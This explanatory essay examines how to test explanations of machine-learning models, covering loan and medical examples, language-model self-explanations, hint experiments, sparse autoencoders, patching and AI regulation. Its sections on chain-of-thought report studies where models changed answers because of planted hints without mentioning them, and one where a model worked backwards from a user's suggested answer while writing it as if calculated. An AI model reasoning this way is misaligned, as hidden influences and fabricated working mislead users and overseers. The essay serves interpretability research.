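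Another approach is to make people think before they see the model's answer. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though participants liked them less. Committing to an answer also has a drawback, because in the student study people were less willing to give up their first choice the longer they had spent on it.

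People are also better at spotting a model's faults when they know that something is wrong. The students who found planted words in film reviews knew that the model had a fault, and the only group that rejected the faulty dog classifier had received a warning. In ordinary use nobody warns people, so they have to rely on their own surprise to notice a problem.

### What surprise leaves unchecked

Suppose a user checks an explanation only when it is surprising. A tool produces 100 explanations, 80 expected and 20 surprising, and 20% of the expected ones and half of the surprising ones are false. These numbers are invented, but they make surprise a fairly strong warning sign.

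| | Expected | Surprising | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| False explanations | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Caught by checking only surprises, at most | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Left uncaught, at least | 16 | 0 | 16 |

Even if every check gives the right answer, the user catches 10 errors and misses 16. Expected explanations are much less likely to be false than surprising ones, but there are four times as many of them. With these proportions, the user misses more errors than they catch whenever more than 10 of the 80 expected explanations, or 12.5%, are false.

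After the checks, the user believes 90 explanations, of which 16 (about 18%) are false. All 16 agree with what the user already thought, and explanations of this kind had the most influence on the property experts. Someone who dismisses every surprising explanation is worse off, because they still believe the same 16 false explanations and also reject 10 true ones that might have taught them something.

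Surprise is still a sensible guide to where to look first. Twenty checks on the surprising explanations find 10 errors, while 20 checks on expected ones would find about four. But checking some expected explanations is also worthwhile. If the user checks 12 surprising explanations and eight expected ones chosen at random, they will catch between seven and eight errors on average instead of 10, but they will have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.8⁸) of finding at least one false explanation they would otherwise have believed. A user who checks only surprising explanations will find errors only in those, and may come to think that an explanation which doesn't surprise them is safe.

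## Do the same tests work for language models?

A loan model outputs a number, and a separate tool has to explain it. A language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text, can write its own explanation when a user asks for one. Researchers can also extract an explanation from its internal activity, as they did with the probes on BERT. The process that produces a written explanation may be largely unrelated to the one that produced the answer. An extracted explanation avoids that problem but depends on a tool, which can introduce artefacts.

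### One sum, two accounts

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of explanation on a simple addition problem. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school.

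The computation they traced inside the model ran along parallel paths instead. One path estimated the size of the answer, going from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "a sum near 92". Another handled the last digits like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two results give 95. The written account is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9, but the traced paths include no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts, and learned to do sums separately.

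The researchers traced the paths by building a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million features, units that often respond to something people can name, such as "ends in 6". A graph of how these features affect each other is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by forcing groups of features in the original to the opposite of their normal activity and observing the output. When they suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the answer changed from 95 to 98, while the estimate of the sum's size stayed mostly the same.

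A more demanding test used a list of scientific references. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of a journal, which it could get by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing that feature with "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected from the memorised table.

The interventions left some things unexplained. An answer of 98 makes sense if the model added 9 to itself after losing the 6. It should then have added 6 to itself after losing the 9 and answered 92, but it answered 91. The method also treats attention, the part of the model that moves information between words, as fixed, so it can't show how the model selects what to add. The researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even when an intervention confirms a path that the tracing found, the model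 may also be using others that the tracing missed.

Other groups have studied addition in other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix and add by manipulating it. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that computes several remainders in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes that the sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5 and 4 when divided by 10. These studies don't confirm the details for Claude, but neither describes the method children learn.

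### How a hint experiment works

A hint experiment requires only questions and answers, whereas tracing requires access to the model's internal activity. Hint experiments suit models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023. They added a bias to the prompt, for instance by attributing one answer to an authority, and found that the models shifted towards the favoured answer without mentioning the bias in their reasoning.

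A typical experiment now goes as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours another option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. Keep the question only if the answer changes to D.
4. Have a judge, usually another language model, decide whether the new reasoning mentions the hint.
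5. Divide the number of mentions by the number of questions kept.

The first three steps are a counterfactual edit, so they show that the hint affected the answer, regardless of how the model explains its answer. The fourth step compares the explanation with this known cause, much as the planted-signal studies compared a heat map with a planted logo.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models mention the hints that change their answers, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more complete. When reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain outputs, increased the use of hints, the rate of mentions stayed below 2%.

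*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models with public weights, several of them released between late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of the runs with a hint. When a hint influenced the answer, the model's reasoning mentioned it in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

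The rate also depended on the type of hint, and was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints that invited the model to agree with someone (53.9%). Young had expected the lowest rates for hints in the metadata and hints about how the answers would be graded. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. A single overall rate for each model can therefore be misleading.

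The measured rate also depends on the judge. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, and for hints that invited agreement, some pairs of judges agreed barely more often than chance. The best models' improvement since the 2025 figures is probably real because it is much larger than 12.9 points, but smaller differences between studies mean little.

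Some answers will also switch by accident. With four options, an answer that changes at random lands on the hinted option about a third of the time. Suppose an irrelevant sentence changes 6 answers in 100, so that about 2 land on the hinted option. Those 2 hardly matter if a strong hint produces 30 switches, but if a weak hint produces 4, half of them may have nothing to do with the hint. In those cases, the reasoning correctly omits the hint. Running the experiment with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint would show roughly how many switches are accidental.

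Users often see a model's final answer but not its reasoning. In a keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. The gap may also arise because final answers are shorter, and a keyword can appear in reasoning that never says the hint mattered. Under either explanation, users who see only the final answer will usually see no sign of the hint.

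### What a missing hint proves

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that an explanation that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short text has to leave out most of what happens in a large network. They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the chains of thought that led to a hinted answer didn't mention the hint.

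They then tested the same reasoning in other ways. When they replaced it with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one combination of model and hint. They also made the model unlearn one step of the reasoning at a time. For one of the models, at least half of the reasoning they could test this way contained a step that mattered to the answer.

These tests show that the reasoning contributed to the answer. They don't show whether the reasoning disclosed what had shaped it, which is what the hint experiment tested. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint could change the answer by changing the reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. They count this in favour of written reasoning. But it would make an unexpected influence harder for a person to find, because the reasoning would look sound and really lead to the answer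 without mentioning the influence.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a case like this. They asked a model for a calculation that included multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't compute that cosine directly. It worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" moved the output away from 0.8. The graph didn't show why the model used the suggested answer.

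The researchers also varied the suggested answer, which anyone can do by editing the prompt. In its reasoning about the cosine, the model kept reaching whatever answer the prompt suggested. In a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, it found that the square root of 64 is 8 regardless of the suggestion.

For further evidence of incompleteness, Zaman and Srivastava had each model answer the same questions many times. If c of n hinted answers come with reasoning that mentions the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen answers does so is

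1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For one model and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% with 16 answers. That sounds high, but if every question had the same rate of mentions, a rate of only 13% would be enough, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. It shows that the model can mention the hint, but a user normally reads one explanation, not 16. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra answers made little difference. By Zaman and Srivastava's own reasoning, these omissions look more like real unfaithfulness.

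### Explanations that make predictions

A hint experiment tests only the cause the experimenters planted. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a broader test. An observer predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question, once with the model's explanation of its original answer and once without. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate, and the paper reports that models' explanations of their own answers do help.

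Suppose the bank uses a language model that refuses Alice's loan and writes that she has too many credit lines. A reader would predict fewer refusals if she had one line instead of three. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the loan officer submits each version 50 times. The model refuses 40 times with three lines and 30 times with one. The 20-point difference has a standard error of about 9 points, so it is probably not due to chance. The officer should also test an edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing the order of the facts in the application. If this also changes the refusal rate by 20 points, the first result is poor evidence about credit lines.

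A model can also write the edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has ten models change a text to reverse their own prediction, then checks whether the prediction flips. It also measures how small the edit is and how well the edited words match those people marked as important. A poor match doesn't make an edit unfaithful, because the model may rely on something people would not have marked.

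Developers can train models to explain themselves better. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports rewarding a model for mentioning factors that influenced its answer and leaving out those that did not. Training on worked examples had taught models to identify the influential factors but not to name them when explaining a decision. With rewards, the correlation between the factors that influenced the answer and those mentioned in the explanation reached 0.664 at best. Zaman and Srivastava warn that training on hints could teach models to mention hints without making the rest of their reasoning more faithful. Such a model would need testing on kinds of influence absent from its training.

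### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

For each word it reads, a language model holds a long list of numbers at every layer, and a single number rarely has one clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild this list, h, from a large collection of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ, with almost every a equal to zero

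Each d is a learned direction, each a is how active that direction is, and b is a constant. Researchers treat the directions as features and name each one after the texts that activate it. There are usually tens of thousands of directions, so they have a language model write the names. To score a name, they show a language model examples in which the activating words are marked correctly or incorrectly, and check whether the name helps it tell the correct markings from the incorrect ones.

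Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomised-network control to this procedure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on several sizes of Pythia, a family of transformers (the type of network behind most language models), and on copies with random weights. The features of the trained and random versions got similar scores in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest.

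The words themselves can explain this, as with the probes on random BERT. A random network turns the same word into a consistent pattern of numbers, so a feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to name. When the researchers gave each occurrence of a word fresh random numbers, the scores fell almost to chance.

They then measured how widely a feature's activity was spread over different words, using the entropy

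H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on word t. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained model, entropy rose in the later layers, as one would expect if features there represent more abstract ideas. In the random models it mostly stayed low. But entropy was also high for the inputs of pure noise, so a feature should have both high entropy and a good name before anyone takes it for an abstract concept.

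The paper's earlier title claimed that sparse autoencoders can interpret random transformers. The current title attributes the result to the metrics, which fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score can't show whether autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones. They cite a study of networks trained on chess games, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Rare words in a text often correspond to rare ideas, so some of what looks like a learned concept may already be in the input. Useful chess ideas are less likely to appear in the input this way.

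### When nonsense scores well

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tried to learn how language models represent the relation between a word like "Labradoodle" and a word like "dog". They began with attention maps, where researchers often take a strong connection between two words as a relation the model has recognised. The maps still looked linguistically sensible after the team shuffled the word representations, added noise or swapped positions. By the middle layers, each position also held information mixed from several words, so a connection between two positions no longer clearly linked two words.

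The researchers also tried to predict properties of things, such as what an animal eats, from BERT's representations of words. They used three published lists of properties, then repeated the test with shuffled and random lists. The ceiling in the table is the score for predicting a list from itself. The first two rows use F1, which combines the share of predicted properties that are correct with the share of correct properties that the method finds. The last row uses a rank correlation.

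| List | Real properties | Ceiling | Shuffled properties | Ceiling for shuffled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

Shuffled properties should be impossible to predict from meaning, but their scores are still between a third and two fifths of those for the real properties. Part of each score therefore comes from the structure of the lists. The gap between the real and shuffled scores could well reflect knowledge about the words. Abdelhalim and colleagues write that the shuffled lists scored nearly as high as the real ones, but their table contradicts this.

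Their other evidence needs similar care. When they replaced the correct categories with random ones, so that a dog, for example, was no longer an animal, the McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. But they left all the other properties in place, so we might expect only a small fall. In a more convincing control, they replaced the Binder values with differences in word length, which have nothing to do with those properties, and still found high correlations. These controls show that accurate prediction isn't enough to establish that the model has the knowledge, but they don't show that BERT lacks it.

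### A neuron with two meanings

Researchers can misname even a feature that depends on training. They often name a neuron by reading the sentences that activate it most and looking for a theme. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in BERT could show one clear theme in one collection of texts and a different theme in another. They attributed this partly to each collection covering only a small part of all possible English sentences.

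Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give a small example of how such a mistake arises. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that pushes the model towards the masculine form could respond to doctors or to men, and no sentence of this kind can show which. Other sentences can:

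| Person in the sentence | If the neuron means "doctor" | If the neuron means "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Active | Active |
| Female doctor | Active | Inactive |
| Male nurse | Inactive | Active |

"This neuron represents doctors" is now a falsifiable claim, because it would count against the claim if the neuron were inactive in the second row or active in the third. Lee and colleagues add that such a claim should also hold in new kinds of text and predict what the model will do there. They cite a feature linked to refusing requests that researchers had found in chat conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

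They also suggest that if the neuron means "male", its role in choosing the masculine form doesn't imply bias, but the bias could be in an earlier part of the model. If the neuron becomes active for "The doctor lost a stethoscope", where nobody's gender is stated, an earlier part may have inferred from the word "doctor" that the person is a man.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. No family meets all three standards, and attention maps meet none. Probes get the top rating for reproducibility, but the dead salmon paper showed that an artefact can be reproducible too.

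### A patch through a dormant path

Interventions inside a network are usually stronger evidence than names, but they can also mislead. In patching, a common method, researchers run the model on two inputs and copy part of its internal state from one run into the other. If the output changes to match the first run's, that part seems to carry the information. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described how patching can mislead when the copied part is a direction that mixes several components.

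A small invented network shows the problem. Its input x is −1 or 1, and it has three internal components:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, and output = 2h₂ + h₃

Nothing uses h₁, h₂ would affect the output but never varies, and h₃ does all the work. Now run the network on x = −1 and patch in parts of the run on x = 1:

| What is copied | State (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
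| h₁ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| h₂ | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| The direction mixing h₁ and h₂ equally | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Copying the mixed direction flips the output, although neither of its components carries information from input to output. The two runs differ in h₁, and the mixed direction turns half of that difference into a change in h₂. This sets h₂ to 1, a value it never has in normal use, and activates an otherwise dormant path. A researcher who tried only this patch would think they had found where the network stores x.

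Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that sensible explanations can also meet Makelov's definition of an illusion. They argued that the illusions his group reported in real models came from the way it had trained and evaluated its patches. Their objection matters because networks often spread information over many components, and a direction can be meaningful even if its parts do little on their own. Patching the parts separately can therefore warn of a possible illusion, but it can't determine whether there is one. It also helps to check whether the patched state resembles any that the network reaches without patching.

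### Which tests carry over

Most of the tests from the loan example have a counterpart for language models, but some need changes, and several can't be done just by sending the model questions.

| Test | What changes for a language model | Possible with questions alone? |
|---|---|---|
| State a claim that could fail | Nothing | Yes |
| Run the explanation again | Compare rates over many answers | Yes |
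| Use a randomised network | Use a score that single-word features can't easily pass | No |
| Edit the input | Add an irrelevant edit for comparison | Yes |
| Switch off or patch a component | Check for dormant paths and unnatural states | No |
| Retrain without a feature | Find and remove training texts, since there is no column to delete | No |
| Retrain with nothing removed | Nothing in principle, but the cost is far higher | No |
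| Confirm on new data | Use several different kinds of text | Yes, for claims about outputs |
| Correct for many looks | Nothing | Yes |

Someone who can only ask a model questions can still test whether a factor changes its answers, and can catch an explanation that makes wrong predictions. They can also compare several available models, but this is a weak substitute for retraining because those models differ by much more than random variation in training.

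Learning how a model reaches its answers is much harder from questions alone. Schoolbook addition and the parallel paths both give 95 for 36 + 59, so correct sums, however many, can't show which method the model uses. The model's mistakes might help, since a lost carry would usually make the answer wrong by 10, while a poor estimate of the size could make it wrong by more.

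## Who has the access, skill and time to check?

Anyone with a login can query a model, but retraining it requires the training data, and checking whether a pattern holds elsewhere may require new records, such as those from another hospital. Few people have all of these. A loan officer who doubts the reasons given for refusing Alice a loan may see only a score and a chart from a model the bank bought from another company. That company's engineers could rerun the explanation in minutes, but they may have no experience with borrowers.

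### What each test needs

The table sets the four levels at which a pattern can be true or false against what the usual tests require.

| Level | Queries | Weights | Training data | Outside data | Domain knowledge | Who normally has these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Yes | For gradient methods | For the baseline | No | No | Developers |
| Model | Yes | To switch off or patch a component | To retrain | No | To choose edits that make sense | Developers; users for simple edits |
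| Data | No | No | Yes | No | To know how the records came to exist | Developers, together with the people who kept the records |
| World | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Domain experts and outside researchers |

Outsiders can sometimes check a model. DeGrave and colleagues could investigate the COVID-19 networks because the X-ray collections were public, which let them count the images and train similar networks themselves. People outside a bank can't do the same with its loan records.

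*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) sorts stakeholders by their relation to a system. In its terms, Alice is a prediction-recipient, because the output affects her but she never uses the model. The loan officer is an expert user, who may have to answer for what happens when she acts on the output. Regulators, accident investigators, courts and insurers are less directly involved but can ask for evidence. Alice has the least access, but she may be the only person who knows that two of her three credit lines are store cards she stopped using years ago.

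Even the organisation that runs a model may not have a copy of it. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that a third of AI uses among the financial firms it surveyed came from third parties. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, which covers the same survey of 118 firms, reports that nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. A bank that uses a supplier's model can edit an application form and see how the score changes, but it may have to ask the supplier for anything more.

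### Who checks now

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The rest described how their organisations used such tools, most often feature attributions and especially Shapley values. The explanations went mainly to the machine-learning engineers who had built the models and wanted to debug them before release. Some loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators also saw explanations, but the people whose applications a model had assessed rarely did.

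These organisations mostly treated expert opinion as the right answer. One company that explained credit models for banks had risk analysts review the Shapley values before launch, to check that the model used the same features a person would. A review like this could catch an X-ray network that relies on the lettering at the edge of the film. But it would count against a network that had found a real difference nobody knew about, such as the one between men's and women's retinas, and it would pass a model whose attribution looked sensible but was wrong.

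Another company, which analysed video of drivers' faces, had separate models for detecting smiles and raised cheeks. Heat maps showed that both relied mainly on the mouth, since people who raise their cheeks are usually smiling. The company accepted this for the smile detector but not for the cheek detector. Its engineers could make such judgements one video at a time, but not for 100 million frames, because averaging heat maps over different pictures produces nothing meaningful.

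More recent studies suggest that practice has not changed much. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people (they could choose more than one answer):

| Answer | People, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 15 |
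| Relied on sanity checks | 13 |
| Used quantitative measures | 12 |
| Ran user studies | 4 |
| Did not evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 8 |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 15 |

When choosing a method, 18 people considered ease of use or documentation, 16 considered popularity, and only 10 mentioned rigorous research. Even so, 26 of the 34 said that explanations had helped them at least moderately, though Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues' *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that 73% of interviewees were dissatisfied with current methods, based on 15 interviews with people who work on language models and similar systems. The two samples are too small and too different to show whether satisfaction or dissatisfaction is more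 typical, but in both, people had trouble judging whether an explanation was any good.

Some teams don't use explanation methods at all. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product managers at nine news organisations about the systems that recommend articles to readers. No interviewee said that their organisation used an explanation algorithm, though one thought the engineers there probably did. Some engineers looked for faults by picking a few readers and going through their recommendations by hand. The four people on one data science team were all generalists because the team could not spare anyone to specialise.

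Checking by hand can work when the right person does it. At one of these organisations, the system had linked a report of arson at a New York synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. The two texts were similar, so the software had worked as designed, but the editors said the pairing might be inappropriate. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study of industry practice, likewise found that interpreting a model often involves people in different roles comparing how they think it works.

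### The case for each kind of checker

Users have a strong claim to do the checking, because they know the domain and they or their clients suffer if a pattern is false. The doctors in Pittsburgh could suggest why asthma seemed protective because they knew what happens when a patient with asthma arrives at a hospital, which a programmer could not have learned from the model even with full access to it.

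But users often lack the time to check and the power to act on what they find. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a one-day workshop with 33 machine learning developers, policymakers, legal experts and designers from five countries. A participant from healthcare said that clinicians need to know how a model works and when it fails before they will feel comfortable overruling it. Some clinicians have no time to learn this, and medical schools may have no room to teach it. The paper suggests that a new profession might emerge to translate between models and clinicians.

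Another participant described front-line staff, such as an official who checks whether farmers comply with the rules. An official who can't override a prediction about a particular farmer grows sceptical of the whole model. Users also have little reason to investigate an odd explanation if nobody can change the result. Even when users have some power, some have more than others. Participants discussed a tool that tells people why a landlord's software rejected them. They expected brokers and experienced applicants to learn how to get accepted, while already disadvantaged applicants would keep being rejected.

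Developers can run many more tests because they hold the weights and the training data. They can run the explanation method on a randomised network, retrain the model without a feature and count the raw records. They would learn more from these tests than a thousand loan officers would from each spending an hour editing application forms. If developers find a fault, they can also fix it for every user at once.

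The objection is that people with access may lack the skill or motivation to check. One person at the workshop said that data scientists know about explainable machine learning but are "clueless" about how to use it. Someone from a financial institution added that data scientists don't ask for training because they put their careers first and will study the subject only when they have to. Developers may also lack a way to act on what they know. One participant's organisation had language models that confused Paris Hilton with Hilton hotels and the city of Paris, but it had no procedure for a data scientist to expose and correct such a link.

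Developers also gain from a favourable reading, which is the best argument for independent auditors. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 20 of the 34 respondents said that increasing trust was a goal of their explanations. Someone with that goal has little reason to look for a test the explanation might fail, or to publish the result. Developers can also deliberately manipulate attributions to hide a model's unfairness, according to research cited in Bhatt and colleagues' workshop report.

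An auditor, however, can usually see only what the developer agrees to show. The developer may also be paying the auditor, and an auditor who visits for a week won't know how a bank's branches fill in their forms. Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees described a partial solution at financial firms, where internal risk and legal teams review each model before release. The American guidance they referred to calls for judging whether the model is conceptually sound, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with what later happened. These reviewers have access and some independence from the model's builders, but they still work for the firm. Insurers might be more sceptical, because they lose money when a system they cover causes harm. McDermid and colleagues note that insurers may set stricter standards than regulators do.

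In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of post hoc explanations of black boxes. That would remove the need to check the explanation tool, and on the pneumonia data it would not have reduced accuracy.

A readable model can still contain a misleading pattern, such as the asthma rule or the creatinine hump. Some systems also have no readable alternative. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer interpretable models where feasible but accept that nobody knows how to build one to replace a large language model. The advice to use a readable model seems right for a loan model with 16 columns, where a bank should need a good reason to choose anything less readable, but a company that uses a language model can't follow it.

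### Records of how the model was built

Each kind of checker lacks something that another has, and a written record can supply some of it. Selbst and Barocas recommend such records for rules that people can't judge by intuition. If a model links survival from pneumonia to a history of skin cancer, a doctor can't tell from the rule alone whether to trust it. But the doctor can ask why the model has this rule, which means asking what its developers did. This includes which patient records they used and left out, what they tried and abandoned, and whether they abandoned it for a good reason or because they ran out of money. Much of this leaves no trace in the finished model, so no explanation method can recover it.

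McDermid and colleagues make a similar point about attributions. A feature may have a large weight because that weight made the model accurate in training, but people chose the training data and decided what counted as accurate. An explanation that justifies the weight has to include those choices.

Even one sentence of documentation can help readers spot a problem. The pneumonia project stated its assumption that patients at very low risk in hospital would also be safe at home, and a doctor who read this could have objected without seeing any explanation of the model. A note on what the zeros in the heart-rate column meant would have warned readers about the flat part of that curve. For Alice's bank, a useful record would state what counts as a credit line, whether unused store cards are included, and which applicants the bank had refused before it collected any data on repayment.

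A record like this can show that developers took care, but careful people can still be wrong. Developers also write these records, and may leave out problems they missed or would rather not disclose. So a record doesn't replace any of the tests. An outsider can use it to work out which test to ask for, but only if someone who knows the domain reads it.

### What a check is worth

Even people with access and skill may decide that checking isn't worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the work of checking against what they stand to gain, and that this is why explanations often fail to make them more careful. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the AI's answer.

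The researchers tested this with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them and was wrong a fifth of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured over-reliance, which they defined as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

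In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. On mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance. Solving a maze that large takes a long time, but following a coloured line until it hits a wall is fairly quick. The researchers had expected the path to help on the medium mazes too, so the results only partly matched their first prediction. Later experiments fit their theory better. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to follow, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

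A maze path is an unusually good explanation because it contains everything a person needs to verify the answer. When SHAP ranks Alice's credit lines second, the loan officer can't verify that from the chart alone. She has to edit the application and rerun the model, or find some records, and either takes far more work than reading the chart. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have argued more generally that explanations help people make decisions to the extent that they let people verify the answer. By that standard, a list of similar past applicants who had one credit line, noting who repaid, might serve the officer better than a chart of scores.

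How much should an organisation be willing to spend on a check? Suppose it will act on a pattern unless a check stops it. Then the most it should pay is

(chance that the pattern is false) × (loss from acting on a false pattern) × (share of false patterns that the check catches)

If a pattern has a 30% chance of being false, relying on a false pattern would lose $50,000, and a check catches 80% of errors, then the check prevents an expected loss of 0.30 × $50,000 × 0.80 = $12,000. These numbers are invented, and in practice the chance that the pattern is false will be the hardest to estimate.

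The rule overstates the check's value because it ignores the true patterns that the check will wrongly reject. Suppose acting on a true pattern gains $30,000 and the check rejects one true pattern in ten. The expected cost of those mistakes is 0.70 × 0.10 × $30,000 = $2,100, which lowers the limit to $9,900.

The organisation could also ignore the pattern, which costs nothing. If a true pattern is worth only $10,000, acting without a check loses money on average, because 0.70 × $10,000 is less than 0.30 × $50,000. Acting only if the pattern passes the check gains 0.70 × 0.90 × $10,000 on true patterns and loses 0.30 × 0.20 × $50,000 on false ones that pass. The average gain is $3,300, which is the most the check is worth in this case. An expensive test therefore makes sense only for a pattern that would be valuable if true.

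The answer also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose there is again a 30% chance that the pattern behind Alice's refusal is false, and a check would catch the error 80% of the time. A wrong refusal costs the bank $2,000 in lost interest but costs Alice $20,000, because she can't open her shop. The check is worth up to $480 to the bank and $4,800 to her. If it costs $1,000, they would jointly gain from it, but the bank has no financial reason to pay and Alice has no access to the model. But if the bank refuses 50 applications a year because of the same pattern, one check covers them all and is worth up to $24,000 to the bank. Lenders will therefore often have a financial reason to test a pattern even when they have none to investigate a single applicant's complaint.

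### What the law requires

Laws can make an organisation care about losses that fall on other people. The European Union's AI Act has three relevant articles and classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk.

- Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions.
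- Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system can understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and disregard or override its output.
- Article 86 gives a person whom a decision significantly affects the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation that made it. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

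Article 14 addresses the complaint about front-line staff who can't overrule a model, but it doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so the delay may not apply to it. But until Article 13 applies, a bank that receives a request under Article 86 may have little information from its supplier to answer it with.

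The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, separately entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. A US lender that turns someone down must send an adverse-action notice or tell the applicant how to get the reasons, which must be specific and the main ones. Selbst and Barocas argue that US credit laws and the GDPR deal almost entirely with inscrutability. These laws can get Alice a description of why the bank refused her, but that description may not help her judge whether the reasons were good.

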